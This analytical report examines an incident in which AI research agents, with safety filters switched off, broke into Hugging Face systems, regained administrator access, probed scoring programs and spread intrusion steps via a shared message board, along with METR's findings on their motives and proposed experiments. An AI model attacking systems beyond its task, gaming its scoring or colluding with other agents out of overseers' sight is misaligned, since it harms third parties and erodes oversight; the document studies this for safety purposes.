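About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported that OpenAI first called the internal model "even more capable" than Sol. In a later summary, OpenAI described it as comparable in scale, which refers to size rather than ability. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents.

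The research model's 95 per cent share of the agents that joined the attack doesn't show that it was more likely to attack. If it also accounted for 95 per cent of all the agents that OpenAI started, the two models joined at the same rate. The published reports leave out some of the numbers needed to check this. One Sol agent repeated a central step of the intrusion, so Sol could perform that step. But Sol agents could read the board, so the agent may have followed instructions there, which is easier than discovering the step.

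Agents' use of the board also depended on the task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. A model with an easier task or a smaller reasoning budget might therefore have stayed off the board without being any less capable.

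#### The safeguards

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full ability. METR thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the actions but did not test this.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary tests, running the model with the harness and system prompt that customers get could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. This is the best evidence that the setup mattered, but it concerns the model's propensity to attack rather than its capability, since a system prompt doesn't remove the ability to break into a server. OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, so the tests can't show which one helped. It had also withdrawn the main research model in late July, so the tests may have used a different one.

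#### The sharing

METR judged that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent had to end its own run to learn how the scoring worked, so only the other agents could use the result. After one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent.

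Having many agents would have helped even without the board. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular weakness, 1,200 agents working separately would have a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them found it. Because of the board, the other 1,199 didn't have to find it again. The investigators could trace this sharing through records of who wrote each message and who read it. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that led back to the same coordinator.

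On 19 July, agents running yet another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Someone who read only the later agents' transcripts could have overestimated what that model can do by itself.

OpenAI also ran a deletion test by accident. The old messages disappeared when it replaced the shared service on 6 July, but agents had begun exchanging messages again by 8 July, so the old messages weren't necessary for the behaviour. OpenAI says it had trained the research model while an earlier board existed, and its review found that serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs. By July, the behaviour may have been in the model's weights. But OpenAI also changed credentials and blocked some routes that week, so the test didn't isolate the effect of deleting the messages.

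#### An experiment that could separate them

An investigator could test all eight combinations of either model, with or without the production safeguards, and with or without a message board, as with the three changes to the June agent. The tests would have to run against imitation targets in a sealed environment. Almost all the runs in the July records had reduced safeguards and a board. Many of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started that week never used the board, but comparing them with those that did could mislead, because they probably had easier tasks or less time. The investigators' transcripts also covered only agents that used the board.

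Finding out how the behaviour arose would require a different investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Changing itself and aiming to become more capable

If the company's agent writes a note and then repairs more faults, it has changed the system it is part of, and that system can do more. This doesn't show that the agent was trying to become more capable. The harness may tell it to write a note after every session, in which case it would write one whether or not the notes helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine does pursue higher scores, but its developers programmed it to do so.

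Logs can show that an agent altered itself, because they record the edit and its later use. They provide evidence of the agent's aim only through what it wrote in its reasoning and what it did when it had a choice.

METR had an AI system read the Hugging Face transcripts and label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. (Each agent could have several labels, and nobody checked the labels in detail.) One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. This evidence suggests that many agents sought greater access and better tools, but mostly to pass their tests.

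Recorded reasoning can leave out the real reason for a choice, so it is useful to compare it with what the agents did. Some agents built tools that did nothing for their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Concern for their own scores doesn't explain this behavior, but training might, since OpenAI had rewarded models for working together. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

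An investigator could learn more by changing the agent's circumstances. If the company's agent stops writing tools when the faults it has to fix are easy, or when the harness no longer includes an instruction to write them, it was probably writing them only to do its job. If it keeps writing tools after it has finished its work, and bypasses a restriction to save them, that would be much better evidence that it was seeking the ability itself.
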